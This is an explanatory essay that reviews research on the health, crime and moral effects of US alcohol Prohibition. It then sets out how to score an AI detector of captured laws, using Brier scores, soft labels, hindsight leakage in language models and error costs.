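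A 10–20% reduction in cirrhosis is compatible with a much larger fall in drinking. Cirrhosis mostly reflects heavy drinking, and heavy drinkers respond less to price, so the ban may have had more effect on people who took an occasional beer, whose drinking did the least harm.

Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, reach a more favourable result for the bans of 1900–1920. They combined several causes of death from alcohol-related disease and from poor decisions, rather than using cirrhosis alone, and found that bans significantly reduced these deaths. They compared states that went dry at different times, which helps to separate the effect of the bans from that of the war. They also corrected the dates of the bans. Six of the 18 state bans in this period took effect two or more calendar years after enactment, so dating a ban from its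 enactment would count some wet years as dry.

Their measure also allows for counties that had gone dry before their states did, which is sensible in principle. But Jacks and colleagues checked the standard county data for a few states in the 1880s and 1890s and found about three-quarters of the entries wrong. For example, the data list all of Ohio as dry from 1883 because of an amendment the courts had struck down. Law and Marks support their result by comparing deaths in formerly wet urban areas with deaths in partly dry areas outside the cities, but errors in the county data could affect that comparison too.

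### Infant deaths and poisoned alcohol

Repeal offers a cleaner comparison because it came long after the war and different places ended their bans at different times. By 1935, 2,120 counties allowed at least some alcohol sales and 991 still banned them. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2017), in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, used this variation to study infant deaths from 1933 to 1939. They assembled 683 groups of three nearby counties: one that allowed sales, one dry county with a wet neighbour, and one dry county with only dry neighbours. They compared changes within each group, so anything that affected all three counties equally, such as a regional recession, could not distort the result.

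Infant mortality was falling everywhere, but it fell less where alcohol became available. Compared with dry counties whose neighbours were also dry, it was 4.0% higher in wet counties and 4.7% higher in dry counties with a wet neighbour. The higher figure for dry counties seems odd because they still banned sales. Jacks and colleagues suggest that many people in wet-leaning counties had already been paying bootleggers' prices, so legal sales created few new drinkers. In dry-leaning counties, more people might start drinking once they could buy cheap alcohol across the county line.

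Extrapolating the estimates to the whole country gives 26,960 additional infant deaths in six years, but the groups include only 1,301 of about 3,000 counties. No records show how much pregnant women drank, so the cause could instead be fathers who became violent or spent the household's money on drink. An earlier version by Jacks and colleagues put the total at 13,665, about half as many, while their 2021 article keeps the higher figure.

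Prohibition also killed people by making alcohol more dangerous. Bootleggers redistilled industrial alcohol, which manufacturers had to make undrinkable by adding poisons. In the mid-1920s federal officials required manufacturers to add far more methanol, which is nearly impossible to remove by redistilling. By one estimate, this policy killed at least 1,600 people a year. New York City's chief medical examiner blamed "poison liquor" of all kinds for 11,700 deaths in 1927.

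In their study of cities, Jacks and colleagues arrive at a figure between these two. They followed deaths in 963 cities from 1933 to 1936, stopping there because new sulfa drugs began saving lives in 1937, in some cities sooner than in others. After a city allowed alcohol sales, its deaths from accidents not involving cars fell by 11.6%, or 3,277 fewer urban deaths a year. This category includes lightning strikes and snakebites as well as poisoning, so the link to bad liquor is indirect. Separate Ohio records give the link some support, as deaths there from "other acute poisonings" fell by 30% after repeal.

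Jacks and colleagues conclude that repeal probably harmed public health in the short run. Their figures imply about 4,490 more infant deaths a year and 3,277 fewer accident deaths, a net increase of roughly 1,200. With the earlier estimate of about 2,280 infant deaths a year, repeal would have reduced deaths by around 1,000 a year. The accident figure leaves out rural areas, and neither figure includes deaths from diseases that take years to develop. The evidence is too weak to show whether the national ban increased or reduced deaths overall.

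Some of the health effects may have lasted a lifetime. *In utero and childhood exposure to alcohol and old age mortality* (2023) linked death records to the 1940 census and compared men who spent their early years under a state or federal ban with men from places where the law had changed less. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The longevity of dry laws* (2025) puts the gain for children born under a ban at 0.17 years of life in old age, or about two months.

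### Homicide

Some argue that Prohibition caused murders because people who trade illegally can't take their disputes to court. Miron (1999), in *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol*, found that homicide rose when the country enforced its bans on alcohol and drugs more strictly. He allowed for the population's age, imprisonment, gun availability and the economy, among other things. But his evidence covers the whole country over most of a century, so another national change that coincided with enforcement could still explain part of the pattern.

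Owens (2011), in *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?*, compared states that banned alcohol at different times and found no average increase in murder. This may be because the bans had two opposite effects. Suppose a state has 100 homicides a year. If a ban prevents 15 killings in drunken fights but bootleggers commit 15 new ones, the total is still 100, although the victims are different people.

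Owens later tested for this by looking at victims' ages. Using modern crime data, she showed that when killings over an illegal trade increase and drunken killings decrease, victims in their twenties make up more of the total. In *The American Temperance Movement and Market-Based Violence* (2014), she found a similar shift as states went dry between 1900 and 1940. In LSE's *Evidence from Prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market* (2014), she adds that the shift was largest in northern, urban states with many foreign-born residents. The stories about gang violence therefore have some basis, even though the overall murder rate didn't clearly rise.

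Cities offer another comparison, because most of them opposed the state bans that rural voters helped to impose. A city forced to go dry is better evidence of a ban's effects than one that went dry because its people were already drinking less. In *Murder and the black market*, Livingston (2016) found that state bans reduced city homicides at first but had no measurable effect after three years. According to a conference version of the paper, the data were yearly records from 64 cities between 1911 and 1929.

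García-Jimeno's estimate that enforcement raised homicide by 15% need not conflict with these results, because having a ban is different from enforcing it. A city that ignores its ban doesn't drive up the price of alcohol much, gives gangs less to fight over, and gets fewer of the health benefits. Anyone who defends Prohibition by pointing to what strict enforcement could have achieved should also accept the violence that came with enforcement.

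### Four verdicts and the replies to them

The economist Mark Thornton argues in *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the ban pushed people towards stronger drink. A bootlegger's largest cost is avoiding detection, and whisky is easier to hide than an equally intoxicating amount of beer. Beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirits prices by 270%, so beer more than doubled in price relative to spirits. Dills and Miron point out that these figures ignore general inflation of about 75%, but inflation doesn't affect the comparison between the two drinks.

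The libertarian objection would remain even if the ban had worked better. Reason's *Prohibition Was Not an Awful Flop* assumes for the sake of argument that good enough results could justify paternalism, but argues that the benefit of less drinking would still have to outweigh the loss of privacy and freedom, the corruption and the growth of organised crime. Libertarians who reject paternalism altogether would say that the state may not punish a person who drinks at home and bothers nobody. The best reply is that many drinkers did harm other people. An infant doesn't choose its mother's drinking, and a wife in 1910 often had little protection from a drunken husband. These harms justify some restrictions on alcohol, but it is harder to see how they justify stopping a careful drinker from buying wine with dinner.

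The historian Blocker thinks the public has underrated the ban. He argues that it lowered consumption and kept its political support until the Depression changed voters' priorities. The long slump in recorded drinking fits his view, since a ban that changed people's habits could keep protecting their health after repeal. The main reply is that much of the improvement came before 1920, and that poisoned liquor offset some of the rest. High taxes and strict licensing might also have kept drinking down without handing the trade to criminals.

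The historian Lisa McGirr judges Prohibition mainly by who suffered from its enforcement. In *The War on Alcohol* (2015), she argues that officers and citizen volunteers enforced the ban most harshly against immigrants, Black Americans and the poor, and that enforcement left a larger federal system of policing and prisons. A defender of the ban could answer that this is a complaint about the police, since officers have also enforced theft laws unfairly and people don't conclude from this that theft should be legal.

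That answer is weaker for alcohol than for theft. A theft victim may complain to the police, but a bootlegger's willing customers have little reason to report the sale, so officers must decide where to look. Prejudice can therefore affect enforcement more, and the law's supporters should have expected that. The health studies neither confirm nor refute McGirr's claim. Jacks and colleagues found no systematic difference between repeal's effects on Black and white deaths in cities, but deaths are weak evidence of whom the police searched or arrested.

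Schrad offers the most sympathetic verdict in his global history *Smashing the Liquor Machine* (2021). He argues that prohibitionists mainly opposed the liquor traffic, meaning the business of profiting from other people's addiction, and were much less interested in policing private drinkers. He groups them with reformers in other countries who saw alcohol as a tool of empires and corrupt governments. The Eighteenth Amendment partly supports his argument, since it left drinking itself legal.

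Even if the reformers had good motives, Prohibition could still be bad policy. It closed the saloons, but much of their trade passed to sellers who paid no tax, weren't inspected and sometimes sold poisonous liquor. The Gothenburg system, which gave the profits from liquor to the public, would have dealt with exploitation more directly. Schrad can reply that this system had no organised following in the United States, so reformers had to choose between a ban and the saloons. That is a reason to judge the reformers kindly, but it doesn't show that the ban was better than the saloons.

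### One set of facts under different weights

These writers disagree partly about what happened, but they would still disagree if they accepted the same facts. Suppose they all compared the ban with the saloon trade it replaced and scored it +6 for health, −5 for liberty, −4 for equal treatment and −3 for respect for the law, where positive numbers mean improvement. These scores are invented, and the health score is higher than the evidence clearly supports. Each writer then multiplies each score by the weight they give that value and adds up the results.

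| Judge | Health | Liberty | Equal treatment | Respect for law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts health first | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +3.0 |
| Puts liberty first | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.5 |
| Puts equal treatment first | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −2.0 |
| Weights all four equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.5 |

The judge who puts health first approves of the ban and the others condemn it, though none of them has the facts wrong. If the other three values share the remaining weight equally, a judge approves whenever the weight on health is above 0.4.

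New evidence can change some verdicts but not all. A judge who gives health a weight of 0.5 and splits the rest equally gets a total of +1. If better data halved the health score to +3, the total would fall to −0.5 and this judge would object instead of approving. The judge in the first row would still approve, and the others would still object. A change of that size is realistic, given that the estimate of infant deaths roughly doubled between two versions of the same paper.

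Schrad's verdict does not fit the table well, because he and Thornton disagree about what liberty means, and medical or crime data can't settle that. Someone who thinks addiction and a predatory saloon trade made workers less free might score the ban at +2 for liberty instead of −5. With equal weights, that changes the total from −1.5 to +0.25.

The verdict also depends on what Prohibition is compared with. Suppose a well-run system of public liquor shops would have scored +5 for health and −1 for each of the other values. The judge who puts health first would give it +3.2, slightly more than the ban. So someone who thinks Prohibition was better than the saloons can consistently call it a mistake. In VoxEU's *Legalise it*, Jacks and colleagues face a similar choice in judging repeal, weighing the infant deaths they attribute to it against greater freedom and lower spending on enforcement.

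### How the verdict can still change

Americans disagreed about Prohibition in 1933, and some still do. In May 1919, 53.3% of Texas voters supported a state ban on alcohol. In August 1933, 61.4% voted to end the national ban, but two years later only 54.3% voted to end the state ban. Even then, Texarkana, Texas, stayed dry because its county had banned alcohol in 1911. Restaurants there could not serve mixed drinks until 2006, and shops could not sell beer and wine until 2011.

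National attitudes to drinking are also changing. In August 2025 Gallup found that 54% of American adults drank alcohol, the lowest share since it began asking in 1939. For the first time, a majority (53%) said that even moderate drinking was bad for health, up from 45% a year earlier.

These answers affect the factual part of the verdict, but they do not measure support for a ban. Many people who think sugar is unhealthy would strongly oppose outlawing it. But someone who comes to believe that two drinks a day are harmful has a reason to raise the ban's health score, even if they care about liberty as much as before. If enough people did this, Prohibition might come to look like a clumsy early attempt to solve a real problem, even though nothing about how Congress and the states passed it would have changed.

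### Judging the content of a law and how it passed

Whether a law is good and whether a group captured it are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. The table uses the wider definition of capture.

| | Captured | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| Good law | A rule requiring clean drinking water that chlorine makers obtained against voters' wishes (an imaginary case) | Woman suffrage, if all adults count |
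| Bad law | The federal margarine tax | Washington State's 1914 ban, for anyone who thinks liquor bans are wrong |

The chlorine makers' rule might save thousands of lives, but an AI system would be wrong to treat it as evidence of what voters wanted. By contrast, a libertarian can condemn Washington State's ban and still accept that it accurately reflected what voters there wanted in 1914.

The Arkansas side of Texarkana offers a real example of a reasonable result from a doubtful process. In March 1935 the Arkansas legislature made every county wet by default and made it hard to call a local vote on going dry, partly because the federal government was pressing the state over misspent relief money. Alcohol became legal in Miller County, which includes that side of town, without its voters choosing it. They may well have wanted legal alcohol, but the law is weak evidence that they did.

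Testers may find it hard to separate the two questions, because disliking a law makes it easier to believe a lobby was behind it. Suppose two testers start with the earlier capture probability of 0.3 for the Eighteenth Amendment, and both assume that two-thirds of captured laws and one-third of other laws are bad. The tester who thinks Prohibition was bad raises the probability to 0.46, while the one who thinks it was good lowers it to 0.18. Both have read the same records from 1919, so the difference comes entirely from their values.

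On the wider definition, a tester can avoid this by leaving out the moral verdict and looking only at what people wanted and who caused any departure from it. Avoiding it is harder on Carpenter and Moss's standard if the tester measures the public interest by adding up gains and losses, because the total depends on the weights given to health and liberty. The tester should then choose the weights before looking at the evidence and publish them, so that readers with different values can redo the sum.

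The designers of an AI system that learns values from law have a particular reason to keep their own moral verdicts out of the detector. If the system discounted every law they thought bad, only the laws they already agreed with would keep their full weight. The system would then appear to have learned society's values while mostly repeating its designers' values.

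## Scoring a detector when the right answer is disputed

Judges who set their moral verdicts aside can still disagree about whether a group captured the Eighteenth Amendment, because the evidence on what the public wanted in January 1919 is close to evenly balanced. A tester can score a detector against a disputed answer by settling the rules before seeing its output:

1. Fix the definition of capture, and give the judges and the detector the same wording.
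2. Choose the answer key. Ask a panel of judges, who haven't seen the detector's output, whether a group captured the law, and record how many say yes.
3. Run the detector on evidence up to 16 January 1919 and record the probability it reports. A bare flag hides the difference between 0.51 and 0.99.
4. Score that probability against the key.
5. Vary the key. Repeat the scoring with other definitions and other panels, and check whether the same detector still comes out ahead.

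Testers have to set the answer key before they see a detector's output. Otherwise, they could choose whichever definition made a favourite detector look good.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a detector reports and the right answer, which counts as 1 if a group captured the law and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A detector that always reports 50% scores 0.25 (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*). *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) calls the score "strictly proper", which means that a detector gets its best expected score only by reporting its actual estimate.

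When the judges disagree, the tester can average the score over them. If *q* is the share of judges who call the law captured,

expected score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

Suppose detector A assigns the amendment a 0.8 probability of capture and detector B assigns it 0.3. If 60% of the judges consider it captured, A's average squared error is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64, or 0.28, and B's is 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 0.33.

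| | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A (0.8) | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Detector B (0.3) | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Always reporting 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best possible score | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The formula is equivalent to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term comes from the judges' disagreement, and no detector can reduce it. The first depends on how far the detector's answer is from *q*, so the detector with the closer answer scores better. A and B swap ranks when *q* is 0.55, halfway between their answers.

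At *q* = 0.6, A beats B, but both do worse than a detector that reports 50% for every law. A tester should therefore always publish that detector's score next to the others.

The meaning of *q* depends on why the judges disagree. If they share a definition and differ over the facts, such as how many Americans opposed the ban, *q* is a rough estimate of the probability of capture. If they use different definitions, *q* only measures how popular each definition is with the panel.

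### Majority labels, soft labels and separate scores

Researchers who train AI systems on human judgements often ask several people to label the same text, and these annotators often disagree. The usual solution is to use the majority label. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) compares this to an election in which the annotators vote for the label they think fits best. The alternative is a soft label, which records the proportion of annotators who chose each label.

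Choosing between a majority label and a soft label can change whether A or B scores better. If six of eleven judges say captured, the majority label is 1, and A does better, at 0.04 to B's 0.49. With a soft label of 6/11, B is slightly ahead, at 0.308 to 0.313. If one judge then switches from yes to no, A's score rises from 0.04 to 0.64 against the majority label, but only from 0.31 to 0.37 against the soft label.

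Soft labels have also worked well in training. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. It compares two versions of the same model, one trained on majority labels and the other on soft labels. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit cases, and the share of these that the model found rose from 0.608 to 0.706 with soft labels. The two versions also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that majority labels force models to be overconfident about ambiguous cases. A detector trained on such labels might learn to report 0.95 for a law like the Eighteenth Amendment.

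With a small panel, even a unanimous verdict is uncertain. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok with three to six annotators per item, sets the soft label at (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 2), where *k* of *N* annotators said yes. By this formula, a law that all three judges on a panel call captured has a soft label of 0.8 instead of 1. The study also splits each flag between hit and false alarm in proportion to the label, so a flag on a law with a soft label of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm.

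The main weakness of soft labels is that they reward agreement with the judges. If most historians are wrong about Prohibition, the detector that best matches their split still gets the best score. A language model is not a good substitute for the historians, even if it saves money. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews studies that found that the spread of a model's answers only partly matches the spread of human answers.

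A single average can also hide a pattern in who disagrees. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) distinguishes a combined label from a record of each annotator's own answer, and a record of that kind lets the tester score each moral view separately. Suppose ten judges also say what they think of Prohibition itself:

| Judges | Share who say captured | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six who condemn Prohibition | 5 of 6 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
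| Four who defend it | 1 of 4 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| All ten | 6 of 10 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

A wins overall only because more of the judges condemn the ban. On the wider definition, a judge's opinion of the ban shouldn't affect the answer, so this pattern suggests that moral verdicts have crept into the key. (It's also possible that some judges condemn the ban because they concluded that a lobby had imposed it.)

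Dropping Prohibition from the test would leave mostly laws like the margarine tax, where the record is fairly clear, so a detector that was wildly overconfident about hard cases would lose no points for it. Most laws that a detector is used on will probably be hard cases. The best choice for Prohibition seems to be a soft-label score, reported with separate scores for each moral view.

The tester should also check how much the result depends on particular judges. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people label texts and images, repeats its analysis with one judgement removed from each item, and again without the three of its 21 annotators who were also its authors. Removing one judgement made little difference. In the panel of ten, removing one judge who said "captured" cuts detector A's lead from 0.05 to less than 0.01. If two of the six who said "captured" had helped to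 build detector A, leaving them out would put B ahead, at 0.29 to 0.34.

### What one law can prove

Suppose the judges all agree that a group captured the amendment, and the detector flags it. The tester wants to estimate the detector's sensitivity, the share of captured laws it flags. Before the test, every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, so the estimate is 1/2. After *h* hits on *n* captured laws, the estimate is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the same formula as for small panels. This one hit therefore raises it to 2/3.

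One hit leaves the detector's sensitivity very uncertain. The probability that the sensitivity is below some value *s* is now *s*², so the middle 95% of the possibilities runs from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 0.16 to 0.99. Even a detector that catches only one captured law in six could have produced this result.

A disputed case is even weaker evidence. If there is only a 60% chance that a group captured the amendment, and the tester knows equally little about the detector's false alarms, a flag raises the estimate of sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6. Fourteen hits on 20 undisputed cases would give an estimate of 0.68, but the interval would still be wide, at about 0.48 to 0.85.

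Prohibition also tests for only one kind of error. If a group captured it, the test can reveal a miss but not a false alarm, and false alarms may matter more. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 laws are captured, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It raises 40 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so only about 30% of its flags are right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 2% would raise that share to about 68%.

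The choice of cases matters as much as their number. Prohibition is an attractive test partly because it failed, which nobody choosing test cases in January 1919 could have known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the same problem in tests that ask models to forecast past events. Question writers today know what happened, so they choose different questions than people would have asked at the time. If testers collect only notorious repealed laws, a detector that flags whatever is unpopular now will look excellent. Testers would do better to draw laws at random from all those that legislatures passed in certain years, before checking which ones survived.

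### How knowledge of repeal gets into the test

Many designers would build a capture detector from a language model, and nearly all such models were trained on text that describes how Prohibition ended. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, distinguish two ways later knowledge can enter a test. The model may have learned it in training, or a search tool may supply documents from after the evidence date.

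Lu and Setiawan measured how documents from after a claim affect fact-checking. On one set of claims, accuracy was 78.2% when the model had only evidence from before the claim and 84.4% when it had all the evidence. They attribute about half of the gain to hindsight itself, since the restricted model also had less evidence. On another set, which contained few later documents, they found almost no effect.

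Date filters help, but they miss some later information. In *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed the filter contained facts from after the cutoff date. At that rate, a detector that read 100 documents about Prohibition would have about a 75% chance of reading at least one with such facts. A tester studying a single law can avoid this by checking each document's date by hand and giving the detector only that fixed set.

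Knowledge from training is harder to keep out, and even a small amount can greatly improve a detector's score. Zhang and Stadie model a contaminated forecast as a mixture of the uncontaminated forecast and the known outcome. Suppose a detector's uncontaminated estimate is 0.3 and the answer key labels the case as captured, so its Brier score is 0.49. If hindsight moves the estimate halfway to 1, it becomes 0.65 and the score falls to 0.12, which is three-quarters of the possible improvement. In their model, the inflation is largest for outcomes that surprised people at the time and that the training text covers thoroughly. The repeal of Prohibition meets both conditions, because the country had never repealed an amendment before and people have written about this repeal ever since.

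However, the leaked fact here is repeal, which isn't the same as capture. If the answer key marks the amendment as not captured, raising the detector's estimate of capture from 0.3 to 0.65 worsens its score from 0.09 to 0.42. Zhang and Stadie's formula doesn't account for misleading leaks, so a tester can't simply use it to correct a score on Prohibition.

Any historian of the United States who serves as a judge will know, as the detector does, that Prohibition was repealed. If the judges and the detector both treat repeal as a sign of capture, the detector will score well because it shares their mistake. The tester can ask the judges for their evidence and exclude any verdict that rests on repeal alone.

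### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is an instruction to ignore everything after January 1919. Li and colleagues tested such an instruction on nine models, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023, then compared performance on questions whose answers were probably in the training data with performance on questions too recent for that. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

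The questions whose answers the models couldn't have seen might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended past those events, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, had a worse score of 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions that were new to both.

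Reading the model's explanation is not a reliable check either. In the same study, more than 98% of the explanations contained no forbidden later facts, yet the advantage remained. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a stricter method that splits an explanation into single claims, dates each one, and generates a new answer from the claims that pass. This should keep later facts, such as the spread of speakeasies, out of the stated reasons, but knowledge of repeal may still affect which permitted facts the model chooses and how it weighs them.

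A capture judgement is especially prone to that problem. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that instructions to forget worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions about later facts, but only 19.2% of the time when the later fact merely affected the answer. One question of the second kind, with a 2018 cut-off, was when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer was 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have foreseen the pandemic that delayed them. Two models built for step-by-step reasoning succeeded on such questions about 48% to 72% of the time.

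Newer models still have this problem. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models economic data for particular months and asked for market predictions, with the correct date, no date, or a false date. All six models from 2026 made more pessimistic predictions when the date pointed to a known crisis, even when the date was false and the data came from another period. None of the 2024 models whose reaction Jia could measure showed this effect clearly. A tester could copy this design by giving a detector the same file on an alcohol ban with no date, with "1919", and with a false date. If the date alone raises the capture probability, some of the original estimate was hindsight.

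Giving the model less to judge also helps. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) distinguishes tasks whose answers would be the same whatever happened later from tasks that need judgement. Reading the House vote from the Congressional Record is a safe task of the first kind, whereas deciding whether the League's telegrams misled Congress needs judgement. A language model could extract the votes, dates and sums of money, while people weigh them by a published formula.

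### Removing names and dates

Rewriting the evidence so that the amendment bans some other product is a useful check for hindsight. But if the detector's capture probability then falls, the drop is hard to interpret, because the rewriting may have removed real evidence as well as the clue to what happened next.

Lu and Setiawan hid the names in 2,554 claims and had a model label them true or false from memory. Hiding the names cut the share of true claims it labelled true from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because most of the claims were false and the model now labelled nearly everything false. Some of the masked claims had become impossible for anyone to judge. One said that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine against an unnamed person, because the software had mistaken COVID-19 for a person. To separate the effect of memory from that of lost information,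 they ran the same test on a model trained before the outcomes. Its results moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that memory explains much of the fall in the newer model.

In finance, lost information seems to be the larger problem. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on transcripts of earnings calls from after its training period, so the model could not have known the results. Removing names and numbers still made its predictions of credit downgrades worse. In the paper's example, a layoff of 10,000 people is bad news from a failing retailer but may be good news from a profitable technology company. In the Prohibition file, a rewrite that hid the war and the nationality of the beer clubs would remove most of the evidence that someone had silenced the opposition.

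Masking can also fail. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, places, dates and numbers in earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A wartime constitutional ban on a popular product would be at least as easy to recognise. Afterwards, the tester can ask the detector to name the law. A correct answer shows that the masking failed, but a wrong one doesn't prove that it worked.

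A better check is to apply the same rewriting to obscure laws from the same years, since hardly anyone has written about their later history. If their capture probabilities fall by 0.2 on average and Prohibition's falls by 0.5, the extra fall of about 0.3 is probably due to hindsight. If they all fall by the same amount, the rewriting has mostly destroyed evidence.

### Models trained only on older text

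A model that has never trained on text from after 1919 would avoid most of these difficulties. Several teams have built models with early cut-offs:

- TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Language Model from 1913*, learned from 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913.
- Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is a family of models with cut-offs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers.
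- *StoriesLM*, a series by the economist Suproteem Sarkar, has a model for each year from 1900 to 1963, trained on American newspapers.
- talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present in *Introducing talkie*, is the largest of these, with text up to the end of 1930.

The 1918 model in the StoriesLM series has the best cut-off, since its training text stops about two weeks before the states completed ratification. But it has only about 110 million parameters and mainly fills in missing words, so it couldn't read a file of evidence and explain a probability. The models whose training text stops in 1913 can generate text, and a tester could supply the facts about the war and the later elections. The cut-off for talkie is too late, because its training text covers ten years of the ban.

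The main obstacle is the models' limited ability. On a school science test where guessing would score about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie scored 35.6%, compared with 51.6% for a small modern model, so it would be unwise to trust either of them to weigh referendums against lobbying. Part of the reason is the shortage of old text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* reports that models trained on dated web text from recent years come close to ordinary models of similar size, though a gap remains on several tasks. Levine and colleagues think they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, so better models of this kind may be possible.

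Models with early cut-offs can also contain information from later periods. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library records sometimes date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes had passed the filter. talkie can also give some information about the Second World War. These leaks were rare, affecting less than 1% of the later events that Luo and colleagues asked about, but a model that recalls little will also show few leaks, and TypewriterLM correctly recalled only about 6% of events from before its own cut-off on the stricter measure. Luo and colleagues add that later values could leak too and would be hard to detect. talkie learned to hold conversations partly from a modern AI model's ratings, and Levine and colleagues admit that this made its behaviour less true to its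 period.

A model without hindsight may also inherit the biases of its sources. The drys printed an enormous amount of literature, while saloon drinkers left much less writing in libraries. A model trained on what survived might overestimate how dry the country was.

For now, these models may be more useful for measuring hindsight than for detecting capture. A tester could give the 1913 and 1946 versions of Ranke-4B the same file on the amendment. Suppose the 1913 version's score is 0.3 and the 1946 version's is 0.6. Hindsight may not explain the whole difference, because the later version also has more information about American politics in general. Zhang and Stadie found that such legitimate knowledge can look just like leakage. In their tests, four of five leading models appeared contaminated on questions whose answers they couldn't have seen. The tester can correct for this by running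 both versions on obscure laws as well. If the later version also scores 0.1 higher on those, hindsight accounts for about 0.2 of the difference on Prohibition.

The same approach would work for recent laws. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024, and finds that models trained on the later period were measurably better at predicting share prices. A tester could use the 2016 model on a law from 2017, although historians may take years to agree on how that law passed.

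### What mistakes cost

The Brier score penalizes errors of the same size equally in either direction, but their consequences differ. If the detector misses capture, an AI system learns a value that the public did not hold. If the detector raises a false alarm, the system disregards a value that people sincerely held.

Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If the detector reports a capture probability of *p*, leaving the law unflagged costs *p* × *M* on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Flagging is cheaper when

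*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. It falls to 0.33 if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 0.67 if a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss. The earlier estimate of 0.3 for Prohibition would justify a flag only if a miss were more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For woman suffrage, at 0.12 when all adults count, a miss would have to be more than 7.3 times as bad.

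Neither mistake is very serious for the magazine editor's question. If the detector fails to flag Prohibition as captured, the assistant might tell the editor to cut a harmless drinking scene, and if it flags Prohibition wrongly, the editor might print the scene and offend readers. But a false alarm on a law against racial discrimination could lead a system to treat fairness towards a minority as a special interest's demand, which seems much worse than giving too much weight to a captured law on milk solids.

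Costs can therefore change which detector is preferable. Suppose 60% of the judges say the amendment was captured, a miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs 2. The threshold for flagging is then 0.67, so detector A flags the amendment and detector B does not. Flagging has an expected cost of 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, while not flagging has an expected cost of 0.6. B is the better choice here, although A has the better Brier score. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that scores based on soft labels test whether a system's probabilities match people's judgements, not whether its decisions are good.

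Deciding how much weight to give each kind of error is a value judgement, and it gives designers another way to bring in their own politics. Someone who dislikes liquor laws could give missed cases among them so much weight that the threshold drops and the detector flags every liquor law. Designers should fix the weights for each kind of use before they see any capture probabilities, and should publish those weights.

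A rule that reduces a law's weight in proportion to *p* needs no threshold. A threshold matters when the choice is all or nothing, such as whether to leave a law out of a system's training data. Even then, the detector could refer doubtful cases to a person. Suppose either mistake carries a loss of 10 and a historian's review, which for simplicity always finds the right answer, carries a loss of 2. Review then has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. If *p* is 0.3 for the Eighteenth Amendment, the expected loss is 3 for ignoring the risk of capture and 7 for flagging the amendment, so the detector should send it to the historian.
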